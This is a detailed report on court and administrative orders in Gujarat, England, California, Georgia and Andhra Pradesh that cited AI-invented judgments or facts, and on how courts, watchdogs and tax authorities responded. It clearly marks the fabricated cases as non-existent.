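Between late September and mid-December 2025, officials in three cases from the Indian state of Gujarat issued orders that cited false law. One concerned Marhabba Overseas, a company in a dispute over the goods and services tax (GST), India's main tax on sales. CAalley, a website for Indian accountants, reports that an additional commissioner of the central government's tax department sent the company a notice on 29 June 2025. The company filed a defence and lost on 26 September.

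Marhabba's lawyers could not find several of the judgments cited against it. Others were real, but the order credited them to the Gujarat High Court when the Supreme Court or another court had decided them. An officer in Gujarat is bound by that state's High Court but not by another state's, so naming the wrong court can make a ruling look binding when it is not.

Marhabba's lawyers asked the Gujarat High Court for guidelines to stop officials from blindly using citations generated by AI. On 20 February 2026, Justices A. S. Supehia and Pranav Trivedi agreed that the concern was justified. According to TaxGuru, an Indian tax website, they found the official's reasoning flawed and deceptive, and thought the official seemed to have used AI citations without reading the judgments. They planned to issue directions for officials who decide legal disputes, gave the company temporary relief and adjourned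 the case to 12 March. TaxGuru's account shows that the case was still open, although the headline of TaxHeal's *Judicial Warning* describes the February ruling as a remand, which would mean that the court had sent the case back.

#### The diamond penalty

The largest sum was at stake in a customs case. On 8 October 2025, the additional commissioner of customs in Surat fined Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya about 4.25 billion rupees (425 crore). The official had concluded that Gadiya declared natural diamonds as laboratory-grown to pay a lower tariff. Gadiya appealed to the Gujarat High Court, which dismissed the appeal on 20 January 2026. On 20 February, judges of the same court expressed alarm about AI citations in the Marhabba case.

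Gadiya then went to the Supreme Court of India and argued that AI had generated several of the judgments and articles cited in the penalty order. Justices Dipankar Datta and Sheel Nagu looked up the authorities themselves. Their ruling of 2 September 2026, reported in Supreme Court Cases as *Vijay Ghanshyam Gadiya v. Union of India and Another* (2026), found that some of the cited cases did not exist or had false citations, and that others were real but did not establish the rule the official cited them for.

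The Supreme Court cancelled the penalty and the High Court's ruling without considering whether the diamonds were natural. The government's lawyer did not oppose this. The judges applied an earlier Supreme Court ruling that a decision resting on invented precedents has no legal force. They ordered another officer of the same rank to decide the case and left the customs official's employer to consider disciplinary action. Gadiya got a new decision-maker in the same ruling, whereas the Buckeye Trust had needed a separate High Court case before a different bench took over its appeal.

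The High Court could have found the false citations in January. It is unclear whether Gadiya disputed them there, because the Supreme Court mentions only that he disputed them before it. If he did not, the High Court probably assumed they were real, as appeal courts generally do with authorities nobody has questioned. Even so, the size of the penalty would have justified checking them.

#### Faiz Enterprise

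In the third Gujarat case, the officer admitted to using AI. Faiz Enterprise, a small single-owner business in Surat, lost its GST registration on 15 December 2025. A business without registration cannot lawfully charge GST, which makes it hard to trade with other firms. The owner asked the tax office to restore the registration. The office refused in March 2026, and an appeal within the tax administration failed in May.

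The owner then went to the Gujarat High Court and challenged three of the authorities in the cancellation order. Taxo.online's *GST Cancellation Order Based on AI-Generated Non-Existent Case Laws Set Aside* (2026) sets out the objections:

- *State of Gujarat v. Aarbee Structures Pvt. Ltd.* did not exist.
- *Sri Vinayaga Agencies v. Assistant Commissioner* had a citation that did not match, and its reasoning did not support the officer's point.
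- *Jyoti Tar Products Pvt. Ltd. v. Deputy Commissioner* had the same two faults.

On 13 August 2026 the court said that the officer appeared to have relied exclusively on case law generated by AI, and warned that it might require him to attend in person. A week later he appeared and apologised unconditionally. He explained that he was still on probation and that, through inexperience, he had used AI to draft the order and had cited non-existent and irrelevant judgments. Since the court's warning he had attended a training course on using AI to draft such orders.

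The officer's inexperience explains why he trusted the output, but not why a probationer could cancel a business's registration without anyone checking the cases he cited. Taxo.online does not mention a supervisor reading the order before it was issued. The official who decided the internal appeal could also have looked up the three cases, but may have read only the owner's objections and the officer's conclusion. It is not clear whether the owner had challenged the citations by then.

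The court set aside the original notice, the cancellation of the registration, the refusal to restore it and the decision on the internal appeal. The tax department had already promised to reconsider the whole matter. It had to send a new notice, consider the owner's reply and give reasons for its new decision.

| Case | Order issued | Earlier review that left it in place | Court stepped in | Time |
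|---|---|---|---|---|
| KMG Wires | 27 March 2025 | None | 6 October 2025 | 6 months |
| Marhabba Overseas | 26 September 2025 | None | 20 February 2026, temporary relief | 5 months |
| Gadiya | 8 October 2025 | Gujarat High Court | 2 September 2026 | 11 months |
| Faiz Enterprise | 15 December 2025 | Tax office, then internal appeal | 20 August 2026 | 8 months |

The two orders that had passed a review stood the longest. Each review took time and left the false authorities in place. An appeal may therefore do little to protect people from invented law if the reviewer trusts the first official's citations.

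### The instructions to Gujarat's tax officers

The state tax department issued instructions on AI on 18 August 2026, five days after the court's warning in the Faiz case and two days before the officer had to appear. They apply to officers who decide cases in a court-like way. Bar and Bench's *Gujarat High Court flags use of AI-generated case laws in tax orders* describes them as covering decisions on appeal as well as first decisions. Taxo.online and the legal news site LiveLaw report the main requirements:

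- Officers must verify case law and statutory references that come from AI against primary sources, such as the judgment itself or the official text of the law.
- They must check that a judgment is authentic and find out its current legal status, for example whether a higher court has overruled it.
- If an AI tool has paraphrased the reasoning of a judgment, the officer must reproduce the original paragraph.
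- Officers must consider the judgments that the taxpayer cites.
- A person must oversee research done with AI. The output may assist an officer's legal reasoning but cannot replace it.

The requirement to reproduce the original paragraph is probably the most useful. Like Judge Wingate's rule in Mississippi that staff must print every cited case, it should make the drafter open the source. It also lets the taxpayer compare the officer's conclusion with the court's words, which would help with misused authorities like the other two in the Faiz order. However, the officer could paste in a quotation that the model also invented, so someone still has to compare it with the source.

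Requiring officers to check a judgment's current status could catch real judgments that are no longer good law, which a check that the judgment exists would miss. The duty to consider the judgments a taxpayer cites could help in a case like KMG's, where the company's lawyer said that real High Court rulings contradicted the invented ones. The general requirement of human oversight adds less, because the probationary officer was already overseeing the tool and still signed the order.

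Justices Supehia and Vaibhavi Nanavati copied the internal instructions into their judgment and directed officers to follow them "scrupulously". They said any violation would be contempt of court, which Indian courts can punish with a fine or prison. An officer who skips the check now risks punishment by the court as well as trouble with a superior.

The threat of punishment can deter an officer who knows that AI output may be wrong, but not one who believes it, and an officer is punished only if somebody detects the false citation. In Gujarat, the people who found the errors had gone to the High Court or the Supreme Court. A trader who accepts a small penalty because a lawyer would cost more may never find out that the cited case was invented. The instructions come from the state's tax department, so they would not have applied to the officials in the Marhabba and Gadiya cases, who worked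 for the central government.

### An invented football match in Birmingham

In England, West Midlands Police relied on an invented fact rather than an invented law. The case is included because the error entered an official document in the same way, and because several public bodies later investigated how it happened. Those investigations produced a more detailed account of what happened inside the office than any of the Indian cases did.

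Aston Villa, a football club in Birmingham, was due to play the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv on 6 November 2025. The city council has a safety advisory group of police, councillors and others that advises on large events. On 16 October the group followed a police recommendation and advised that Maccabi's supporters should receive no tickets. The Prime Minister publicly called this the wrong decision, and the group met again on 24 October to reconsider it. The police prepared a written report on their intelligence for that meeting.

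According to the report, Maccabi had most recently played in Britain against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but no such match took place. The chief inspector of constabulary, who oversees inspections of English and Welsh police forces, asked where the claim had come from. Cooke (2026) wrote in a letter to the Home Secretary, *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups*, that someone from the force had clearly told inspectors it came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and had called it "an AI hallucination".

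The West Ham match was only one of the errors. The police had also relied on an account of disorder around Maccabi's match against Ajax in Amsterdam in November 2024. Cooke compared several of their claims with Dutch records and what the Dutch police said.

| Claim in the police report | What Cooke found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | The match never took place |
| The Dutch police deployed 5,000 officers | They deployed 1,200, and said they had mentioned 5,000 in connection with a match in Paris |
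| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal, apparently a member of a pro-Palestinian group |
| Maccabi fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one assault on one driver |
| Several Dutch officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

AI may not have produced all of these. The chief constable later called the figure of 5,000 officers a "professional assumption". A police officer threw away his handwritten notes of a video meeting with the Dutch police after turning them into an email, so nobody can now establish exactly what the Dutch said. But the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), a report by members of Parliament, says that, according to confidential evidence, some of the main claims about Amsterdam also came from a Copilot query.

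#### How much the false information mattered

The West Ham match cannot have caused the advisory group's original decision, because the match first appeared in the report of 24 October, eight days after that decision. The false claims about Amsterdam may have influenced it. On 9 October the group's chair had asked the police for a clearer reason to exclude the visiting fans. The senior officer in charge replied the next day with a letter that, the committee found, contained questionable information partly gathered through an AI search. The chair therefore had some of this material six days before the group decided.

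Cooke watched recordings of the group's meetings and found that the police did not repeat the letter's inaccuracies when they spoke to the group on 16 October, but he thought the false claims would have been in the commanders' minds when they recommended the ban. The police also had real reasons for concern, including intelligence that some people in Birmingham had called on others to arm themselves before the match. The evidence shows that AI-generated claims helped the police to justify the ban, both before the group made its decision and when it reconsidered, but it does not show that the group would have admitted the fans if nobody had used Copilot.

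Both Cooke and the committee blamed confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes. The police had come to see Maccabi's supporters as unusually dangerous, and the false claims supported that view. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, is different, but the two can easily combine. A reader who already expected a claim from Copilot to be true would have been less likely to question it.

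#### The checks the police skipped

Anyone could have looked up the West Ham match in a public list of results. West Midlands Police also had a dedicated intelligence structure for validating information. Cooke found that some of the material in the report of 24 October had not gone through it, and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. Someone at the most senior level of the force still approved the report. Judge Neals's and Judge Wingate's chambers also had normal procedures, and also released documents that had not gone through them.

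The advisory group had asked for information that was "robust and capable of carrying the weight which may be placed on it". The committee criticised the group for not challenging the police account, which its members could have compared with published Dutch reports. Their trust in the police was understandable, because it was the police's job to supply the intelligence. The committee accepted that the group would not have wanted to second-guess a partner organisation, but thought the importance of the decision and the public record of events in Amsterdam called for more scrutiny.

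The force was also slow to find out where the match had come from. When Members of Parliament asked the chief constable, Craig Guildford, about AI on 1 December 2025, he denied that an AI search was responsible and blamed "social media scraping". On 6 January 2026 he told them that the force did not use AI and that the match came from a Google search. He corrected this in a letter on 12 January, saying he had learned of the Copilot search while the force was responding to Cooke's inquiry.

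The committee concluded that Guildford had not intentionally misled it. Nobody had told him about Copilot before the January hearing, although others in the force knew by then. The evidence suggested that someone had used it without authorisation and had not initially told the senior officers. The intern in New Jersey had also concealed using AI. But Guildford had five weeks between the two hearings to find out, and the committee criticised his "remarkable lack of professional curiosity" about a question it had already asked him.

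On 26 August 2026 the police watchdog, the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), announced that it was investigating Guildford, who had by then left the force, three serving officers and a member of staff. It had not yet decided whether any of them should face disciplinary proceedings. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of the briefings. The IOPC is also examining whether Guildford and two of the officers failed in their duties over the report, including whether Guildford made sure someone had checked it.

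## Appeal courts review orders drafted by one party, spring 2026

In a speech to Georgia's lawmakers about the state's courts on 4 February 2026, Chief Justice Nels Peterson warned that lawyers who cite nonexistent cases could face serious discipline. But he thought the risk to the court system was "relatively minimal so long as judges read the cases that are cited to them". He was more worried about people using AI to fake recordings or photographs as evidence, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Georgia's chief justice suggests AI could help those without lawyers* (2026).

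Over the next four months, appeal courts in California and Georgia decided three appeals in which the trial court had cited invented cases in a ruling. Each time, the text came from a lawyer in the case. Two of the rulings began as proposed orders, like the one in the Georgia divorce case *Shahid v. Esaam*. In the third, the judge seems to have pasted a passage from a lawyer's closing brief.

### How a lawyer's draft becomes a ruling

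Trial judges often announce a decision at the end of a hearing. A busy judge may then tell one of the lawyers, who already know the file, to put it in writing. The Volokh Conspiracy's *California Appeals Court Upholds Trial Court Order That Cited Hallucinated Cases* describes the practice as "pretty common" in some trial courts.

Some draft orders only record what the judge has announced. Others are complete rulings with facts, reasons and authorities, and a judge who agrees with the result may sign one without having written any reasons. A lawyer who drafts a complete ruling has usually just written a brief on the same question, and the easiest method is to reuse its arguments and citations. The judge can change the draft, and the other side can normally object to it, but once the judge signs, the party's arguments become the court's own findings and reasons.

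Before signing, a judge should compare the draft with the decision and the evidence, and look up the authorities it cites. Comparing it with the decision is easy because the judge remembers the decision. Looking up the authorities requires a database search, and a judge who has already decided the case has little reason to expect problems with them.

In *Torres Campos v. Munoz*, decided on 5 March 2026, California's Court of Appeal accepted that trial courts must often rely on the parties to write orders. But Justice Martin Buchanan wrote that both the court and the parties must verify that the citations in every order are genuine and support the points made. The State Bar of California's *Is the Use of AI a Choice?*, a set of materials for a panel discussion, reproduces the opinion.

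The state's written rules were less clear. Under a California standard in effect since September 2025, judges who use generative AI should take reasonable steps to verify its output. Eight days after its decision, Buchanan's court added to its opinion that it thought the standard, on its face, applied only when judges or their staff use the AI. On that reading, the standard would not cover a judge who signs an order that a lawyer drafted with ChatGPT. The court had already recommended that the state's Judicial Council or another committee consider rules on checking citations, particularly in orders that the parties draft.

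### The dispute over a dog

Joan Pablo Torres Campos and Leslie Ann Munoz ended their domestic partnership in July 2022. Two years later Torres asked the family court in San Diego for shared custody of their dog, Kyra. California law lets a court decide who looks after a pet when a couple separates. Munoz's cousin, Roxanne Chung Bonar, represented her for free.

Bonar wrote to Torres's lawyer that Munoz would rely on two precedents about the well-being and stability of the people in a custody dispute. One was *Marriage of Twigg*, supposedly a California Supreme Court decision from 1984. It does not exist, and the citation leads to a criminal case, *People v. Mozingo*. The other was *Marriage of Teegarden*, supposedly from 1995. The real *Teegarden* dates from 1986, has a different citation and concerns financial support for a disabled husband.

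Munoz then cited *Twigg* in a written declaration to the court. Torres filed a reply that disputed her statements but not *Twigg*. On 19 September 2024 a court commissioner, acting as a temporary judge with both sides' consent, heard the couple. The commissioner made no order for visits and told Torres's lawyer to write up the decision.

The losing side's lawyer therefore wrote the reasons for the ruling against her client. Her draft cited *Twigg* and *Teegarden* as cases that require a court to consider the parties' well-being and stability, and it concluded that contact between the former partners would harm their mental stability. The commissioner approved the draft as matching the oral ruling. That comparison was easy to make, but it could not show whether the cases were real.

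It is unclear why the lawyer included the cases, because nobody made a transcript of the hearing. Bonar could not remember whether anyone had argued them at the hearing. Munoz's declaration cited only *Twigg*, so *Teegarden* probably came from the hearing or Bonar's letter. If the commissioner had mentioned both cases aloud, an accurate record of the ruling had to include them. But the lawyer should then have warned the court that they did not exist, which she could have done only if she had looked them up.

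#### Where the two cases came from

Torres's side did not question the cases until about a year after the hearing. The appeal court had dismissed his appeal in August 2025 because he had not filed a brief, and had refused his first request to revive the appeal. In the second request, his side told the court that the authorities were invented.

Bonar called the accusation "entirely unfounded" and blamed the other lawyer's poor research. She also supplied a decision date for *Twigg*, 5 July 1984, and page references in two more series of law reports, all of them false. When the court asked her for a copy of the decision, she admitted that it did not exist.

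Munoz said a paralegal friend had sent her an article on Reddit about pet custody. Its author, a blogger and animal rescuer named Sassafras Patterdale, called *Twigg* a "watershed" decision. Bonar recalled someone reading the article aloud at a family dinner. Nobody established where the blogger had found the case, so it is unclear whether AI invented it. Buchanan wrote that the false *Teegarden* citation had apparently come from AI.

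The additional details about *Twigg* were not in the article or in the commissioner's order. Bonar had no paid subscription to a legal research service and conceded that the details might have come from AI tools. A lawyer who tried to check *Twigg* with a chatbot could easily have received a false confirmation, a date and two more citations.

Bonar said she repeated the cases on appeal because they were in the family court's official record and she assumed somebody had vetted them. But she had put *Twigg* before that court herself. Torres's lawyer copied it, the commissioner signed the order, and Bonar then treated the order as evidence that the case was real. *Citation Laundering*, by James Mixon, a managing attorney at another division of the California Court of Appeal, is named for the way false cases gain legitimacy by passing through real legal documents, and uses the dog case as its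 example.

#### Why Torres lost the appeal

Buchanan agreed with Torres that the commissioner had made an error. Courts have wide discretion over pets, but they must exercise it according to law. He held that a court abuses its discretion if it relies "in material part" on fictional cases. The invented precedents might have led the commissioner to give too much weight to the parties' stability.

The court nevertheless upheld the order because of forfeiture, the rule that a party loses the right to complain of an error by not objecting in time. The rule gives the trial judge a chance to correct a mistake at once and stops a party from saving it for an appeal. Torres's lawyer had failed to object and had written the false citations into the order herself. The court could have overlooked the forfeiture but declined to, because doing so would have excused her failure to verify the citations.

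The result is harsh for Torres, who bore the consequences of a mistake that two lawyers and a commissioner all made. Buchanan himself wrote that the commissioner had an independent duty to check the cases, and forfeiture leaves that failure without a remedy. But Torres's lawyer was the last person to handle the text before the commissioner, and she had known about the cases since Bonar's letter. Buchanan also called the circumstances "highly unusual", so a party who merely failed to notice a false case in the other side's draft could argue that the ruling does not apply, although the court also counted Torres's silence against him.

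Torres might have lost anyway, because the order also found that he had no substantial relationship with Kyra, whom he had not visited in the past year. He also wanted the appeal court to adopt a new test for pet custody, but it refused to consider this without a record of the hearing. In *Shahid*, by contrast, the appeal court set aside the trial judge's order even though the transcript was missing. Buchanan cited *Shahid* with approval, but Shahid's own lawyer had not written the order in that case.

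The court fined Bonar $5,000 and reported her to the State Bar. In two earlier cases, California appeal judges had imposed fines of $1,500 and $1,750 for invented authorities. Buchanan considered Bonar's conduct more serious because she had defended *Twigg* after the warning and had never fully explained where the extra details came from. The court did not penalize Torres's lawyer, although her client lost because she had failed to check.

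### The order refusing Hannah Payne a new trial

The Georgia case began in May 2019, when Hannah Payne, then 21, saw a pickup truck run a red light, hit another vehicle and drive away. She followed the driver, Kenneth Herring, and blocked his way with her car. He died of a gunshot in the confrontation. A jury convicted her of murder in December 2023, and she is serving life plus 13 years. Court TV's *Court that denied Hannah Payne new trial cited nonexistent cases* (2026) reports that she asked for a new trial on the ground that her lawyer had not researched two possible defences, citizen's arrest and defence of others.

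Deborah Leslie, an assistant district attorney in Clayton County, filed briefs opposing the request and drafted an order refusing it. Judge Jewel Scott signed a version of the draft on 12 September 2025. Georgia's Court of Appeals had cancelled the order in *Shahid* less than eleven weeks earlier.

#### The draft and the signed order

Neither side had told the Supreme Court of Georgia about any false citations when it heard Payne's appeal on 18 March 2026. After both lawyers had argued, Peterson told Leslie that Scott's order cited at least five cases that did not exist and at least five more that did not support the points made, and that it contained three false quotations. He asked whether these had been in the draft she gave the judge. Leslie said she did not believe so and that someone had revised her order.

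Her answer implied that the invented cases came from Scott or someone in the judge's office. But Peterson pointed out that the same cases were already in Leslie's brief to the trial court. Law&Crime's *Citations to cases that don't exist* compared the two versions of the order and found that the draft had 37 pages and the signed order 33, with the same number of citations. The equal count does not prove that the citations were identical, and layout may explain some of the difference in length. But if someone did cut text, they worked on the draft closely enough to shorten it and still left the false cases in.

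The court ordered the prosecutors to explain. It also demanded the draft and every communication with the trial court about it, including any request for one, according to a motion that The Steel Law Firm (2026) filed for Payne. On 27 March Leslie admitted in an affidavit that she had used AI for the briefs and the proposed order and had not verified the cases it generated.

The Supreme Court's decision of 5 May in *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State*, Land (2026), gives the final count, which includes invented authorities and real ones that do not support the point they were cited for. The figures overlap, so they cannot be added to get a total.

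| Document | Bad citations |
|---|---|
| Signed order, September 2025 | At least 11: nine on the court's list, plus *Bryant v. State* and *Hamm v. State* |
| Leslie's briefs to the trial court | 12 that Leslie identified beyond the court's nine, plus *Hamm* |
| Leslie's appeal brief, December 2025 | Nine that she withdrew |

Even Leslie's correction was incomplete. She listed *Bryant* among the cases that did not support her argument, but the court found that it appeared not to exist. She also missed *Hamm*, a misused authority cited in her briefs and in the order. She made these mistakes even though the state's highest court had ordered her to account for her citations.

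Scott had two chances to discover the invented cases, first in the brief and then in the draft. Payne's side had the same chances and a strong motive to use them. Her appeal lawyer, Andrew Fleischman, apologised to the court for missing the errors and explained, "I sometimes don't read all the cases cited in my opponent's brief". He told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that, in his experience, lawyers may misread a decision or quote it out of context, but only AI invents one (*Chief justice presses Clayton prosecutor about citing cases that don't exist*, 2026).

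#### Sanctions and a new order

Leslie argued that the mistakes had made no difference. Court TV's *Prosecutor apologizes for fictitious cases cited by AI in Supreme Court brief* quotes her affidavit, in which she wrote that the state's position "did not depend solely" on the bad authorities. Her superior, District Attorney Tasha Mosley, apologised to the court but still believed that the facts and the law supported the conviction. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton DA apologizes to chief justice for prosecutor's use of AI* (2026) quotes Fleischman's reply, "With respect, how would you know?" He exaggerated when he added that the prosecutors had not researched any real cases, but he was right that someone has to find the real law before claiming that it leads to the same result.

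The Supreme Court vacated Scott's order, which had stood for almost eight months, and sent the case back for a new order without ruling on whether Payne should have a new trial. Land wrote that the false citations had "sidetracked" the justices from Payne's appeal.

The court suspended Leslie from practising before it for six months. To return, she must complete 12 extra hours of training in ethics, brief writing and the proper use of AI in law, and then apply for reinstatement. The court also reprimanded Leslie and the district attorney's office. Two justices, LaGrua and Colvin, dissented from the reprimand of the office because Mosley had already apologised, disciplined Leslie and promised a policy on AI. Mosley's office had suspended Leslie and filed a complaint with the State Bar.

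The court was milder towards the judge, Scott, whom it did not sanction. It did not explain how she had missed the false cases, but it did not rule out action by the body that disciplines Georgia's judges. It "strongly encourage[d]" trial courts to review proposed orders carefully because a lawyer might have used AI to write them. For Payne's case only, it ordered that the new ruling contain no false or misattributed citations and that neither party's lawyers prepare it.

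Scott must therefore write reasons without a prosecutor's draft, which gives Payne some assurance that the judge will consider her arguments afresh. But the instruction does not stop a judge from copying passages from a party's brief, and a ruling from Fresno County, California, shows how that can happen.

### The judge who had a warning

In the Fresno case, a mother, whom the appeal opinion calls Bethany, asked for a restraining order to protect her son, H. C., from his father, Rudy. She alleged that Rudy had hit the boy. After four days of evidence, Rudy's lawyer argued in a closing brief that behaviour which disturbs someone's peace counts as abuse only if it is persistent, egregious and intended to do so. The only decision the lawyer cited on this point was *Enrique M. v. Angelina V.* (2005) 15 Cal.App.5th 788.

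The decision does not exist. A real case with the same name dates from 2004 and concerns a father's request to change a custody order. A California lawyer could have spotted the error in the citation without a search. It places a 2005 decision in "Cal.App.5th", the fifth series of the state's appeal reports, but decisions from as late as 2012 are in the fourth series.

Bethany's lawyer looked up the case and told Judge Irene Luna that it did not exist. The lawyer also pointed out that the brief had misstated the law on domestic violence. Rudy's lawyer had argued that Bethany had to show a reasonable fear of immediate bodily harm, but the statute lists this as only one of four kinds of abuse. Another is causing or trying to cause bodily injury, which Bethany said Rudy had done.

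Luna ruled for Rudy and relied on both the invented case and the false account of the statute. The California Court of Appeal's *H. C. v. Contreras* (2026) prints the judge's passage and the matching passage from the brief one after the other. They match almost word for word, with "Mother" in place of "Bethany" in the judge's version. Both also lack a space after a section symbol, which led the appeal judges to suspect copying and pasting.

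The quoted texts also differ in a way that the appeal judges did not mention. The brief required an "objectively reasonable" fear, while the ruling required only a "reasonable" one. Someone had therefore edited the sentence that Bethany's lawyer had challenged, without correcting its main error. The two texts do not show whether Luna rejected the lawyer's warning or never read it.

Both errors made it harder for Bethany to obtain protection for her son. The invented case supported a strict test for disturbing someone's peace, and the misreading of the statute excluded claims of past violence unless there was also a fear of immediate harm. Checking that the cited authorities exist would have exposed *Enrique M.* but not the misreading, because the statute is real. To discover that error, Luna had to read the section and notice that its four kinds of abuse are alternatives.

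Luna had another chance to reconsider on 27 December 2024, nine days after the tentative ruling, when Bethany asked for a statement of decision. In this statement, a California judge must explain the factual and legal basis for a ruling. One of its purposes is to let the judge review and correct the intended decision, but Luna never responded to the request.

The appeal court reversed the ruling on 28 May 2026, more than 17 months after Luna had issued it. The judges based the reversal on the two legal errors and the missing statement of decision. They sent the case to a different judge, which the Georgia court had not done for Payne. They quoted the rules against misleading a court but did not fine Rudy's lawyer. Their opinion does not mention AI, so it does not establish how the lawyer got the false case. They did not publish the opinion as a precedent, and California's rules generally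 prohibit lawyers and courts from citing unpublished opinions.

The case weakens one of the reasons for the forfeiture in *Torres Campos*. Buchanan was confident that the commissioner would have avoided the error if Torres had objected in time, but Bethany's lawyer objected promptly and accurately, and the invented case still went into the ruling. A timely objection would probably prevent the error in most courts, since few judges would knowingly cite a case that does not exist. Bethany's objection did protect her on appeal from the accusation that she had kept silent.

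### Peterson's condition

Peterson was right that reading the cited cases can expose errors. Anyone who looked up *Twigg* would have found a criminal case, and a search for *Enrique M.* would have revealed the wrong year and citation. He was also right to ask judges to read the cases rather than only confirm that they exist, because at least five of the authorities in Scott's order were real but did not support her reasons. His own court found the errors in *Payne* by examining the citations after both sides had missed them.

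However, the trial courts in these three cases apparently did not do this reading. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Clayton prosecutor admits using AI in filings flagged by chief justice* (2026) made the same point about Scott's order when it recalled the speech Peterson had given less than two months earlier. Judges are less likely to do this reading when the citations are in a proposed order. Peterson spoke of cases "cited to" judges, as a lawyer does in an argument the judge has yet to accept or reject. A proposed order usually reaches a judge who has already decided or is about to agree, so its citations look like support for the judge's own view.

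Lack of time cannot fully explain the failures either. Checking Scott's 33-page order would have taken a lot of work, but Luna only had to look up one case, and a lawyer had already told her what she would find.

Whether the risk is "minimal" also depends on who bears it. Peterson was speaking about the court system, and he may well be right that judges sign orders with invented law in a tiny share of rulings, though three cases are little evidence of how often it happens. The harm to the people concerned was considerable. Payne has to wait for a new decision while serving a life sentence, Bethany spent more than 17 months without the order she had sought for her son, and Torres had no remedy.

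There are probably more such orders than the known ones, since even an appeal may not expose the problem. Neither side in *Payne* had noticed the invented cases, and the justices might have upheld the order if they had also trusted its citations.

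## What a decision resting on invented law is worth, 2026

In July 2026 the Supreme Court of India held that an invented citation always cancels a decision, a few months after an Indian High Court took nearly the opposite view. The appeal courts in Georgia and California did not adopt that rule, and the California court left the order about the dog in force.

### Four invented judgments in Vijayawada

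Gummadi Usha Rani was a defendant in a land dispute that began in 2019 in Vijayawada, a city in Andhra Pradesh. In December 2024 the state's High Court told the trial court to appoint an advocate commissioner, a lawyer who inspects a property and reports to the court. With the local surveyor's help, the commissioner had to establish whether the disputed land lay within a plot that one of the defendants had bought in 1989.

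The defendants asked the trial judge to strike out the commissioner's report, alleging that the commissioner had colluded with the plaintiffs and had not used the surveyor. On 19 August 2025 the judge refused, reasoning that the report was only one piece of evidence and that the defendants could challenge it at trial. She cited four judgments that do not exist, with references to *Supreme Court Cases*, a series of law reports. One reference gave the year as 1071, probably in place of 1971, an error a reader could have noticed without looking up the case.

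The defendants complained to the High Court, where Justice Ravi Nath Tilhari asked the trial judge for an explanation. According to Tilhari in *Civil Revision Petition No. 2487 of 2025*, she replied that she had used an AI tool for the first time and believed the references it displayed. She looked for the judgments in law journals and official databases only after the High Court's request, and could not find them.

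Tilhari accepted the trial judge's explanation and upheld her order on 21 January 2026. He held that an order can stand even if it cites judgments that do not exist, as long as it states the law correctly and applies it correctly to the facts. He then cited real Supreme Court decisions. The Court had held in *Bandhua Mukti Morcha v. Union of India* that either party may dispute a commissioner's report, and in a later case that the report may help a court but does not bind it. Tilhari left it to the trial to decide whether the commissioner had worked without the surveyor.

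The defendants took the case to the Supreme Court of India, where Justices P. S. Narasimha and Alok Aradhe responded on 27 February in *Gummadi Usha Rani versus Sure Mallikarjuna Rao* (2026). They wrote that the case concerned them because of the process, not the decision on the merits. They said that relying on non-existent judgments was misconduct that would have legal consequences, and "not an error in the decision making".

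The choice of word matters because appeal courts treat errors and misconduct differently. When a judge makes an error, the appeal court can ask whether the result is right anyway, as Tilhari did. If the fault lies in how the judge reached the decision, a correct result does not cure it. But "misconduct" suggests personal blame, which hardly suits a judge who made an honest mistake with an unfamiliar tool. The February order does not discuss her explanation. In July the same two justices reserved "misconduct" for lawyers who cite unverified AI precedents and called a judge's reliance on them a "serious lapse".

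The Supreme Court temporarily barred the trial court from acting on the commissioner's report. It also asked the government's two most senior lawyers and the Bar Council of India, which regulates the legal profession, to respond. *Use Of AI-Generated Fake Judgments* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that at a hearing on 5 May the justices asked the Bar Council to form a committee of experts but made no formal order, and set the next hearing for 26 May. It also says that a litigant had cited the four judgments, but the trial judge took the blame in her own report. Her report is better evidence, since she had no reason to take the blame for a party's mistake.

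At the May hearing, the justices blamed the problem partly on India's lack of "sovereign" language models, meaning models under national control. Such a model probably would not help by itself, since it could invent citations too.

### The insolvency of Essel Infraprojects

Narasimha and Aradhe stated their general rule on 2 July, in a much larger commercial dispute. Essel Infraprojects had guaranteed loans from Jammu and Kashmir Bank to another company, which stopped repaying them. The bank asked the National Company Law Tribunal in Mumbai, which handles company insolvencies, to open proceedings against Essel as guarantor. The tribunal agreed on 28 August 2024. It put an insolvency professional in charge and imposed a moratorium, a temporary stop on creditors' claims.

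Pooja Ramesh Singh, a director whose powers the insolvency had suspended, appealed to the National Company Law Appellate Tribunal. Singh argued that a demerger and a later amalgamation had moved Essel's liabilities to another company. The bank's 2017 letter renewing the loan did not mention the guarantee, and Singh argued that the bank had therefore given it up.

The appeal tribunal dismissed the appeal on 11 September 2025. It relied on a clause under which the guarantee would survive an amalgamation of the guarantor. It also listed six decisions that the first tribunal had cited for the view that the guarantee still applied, and did not notice that anything was wrong with them.

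The director's lawyer, Madhavi Divan, began the Supreme Court hearing by pointing out that the citations were false. Nobody disputed this, but the justices examined the six themselves. The Supreme Court of India's *Pooja Ramesh Singh versus Jammu and Kashmir Bank Ltd* (2026) gives these findings:

| Decision cited by the tribunal | What the justices found | Would an existence check have caught it? |
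|---|---|---|
| *ICICI Bank v. Urban Infrastructure Real Estate*, (2019) 16 SCC 528 | Non-existent citation | Yes |
| *V.S. Dempo & Co. v. Reliance Communications*, (2021) 10 SCC 176 | Non-existent citation | Yes |
| *Sarbjit Singh v. Union Bank of India*, (2022) 7 SCC 464 | Non-existent citation | Yes |
| *State Bank of India v. Shree Ram Urban Infrastructure*, 2020 SCC OnLine SC 341 | The number belongs to *M. Subramaniam v. S. Janaki*, and the quoted paragraph does not exist | Yes, if the reader compared the name with the number |
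| *Everest Kento Cylinders v. Union of India*, (2015) 2 SCC 1 | Correct citation, invented paragraph | No |
| *Canara Bank v. N.G. Subbaraya Setty*, (2018) 16 SCC 228 | Correct citation, invented paragraph | No |

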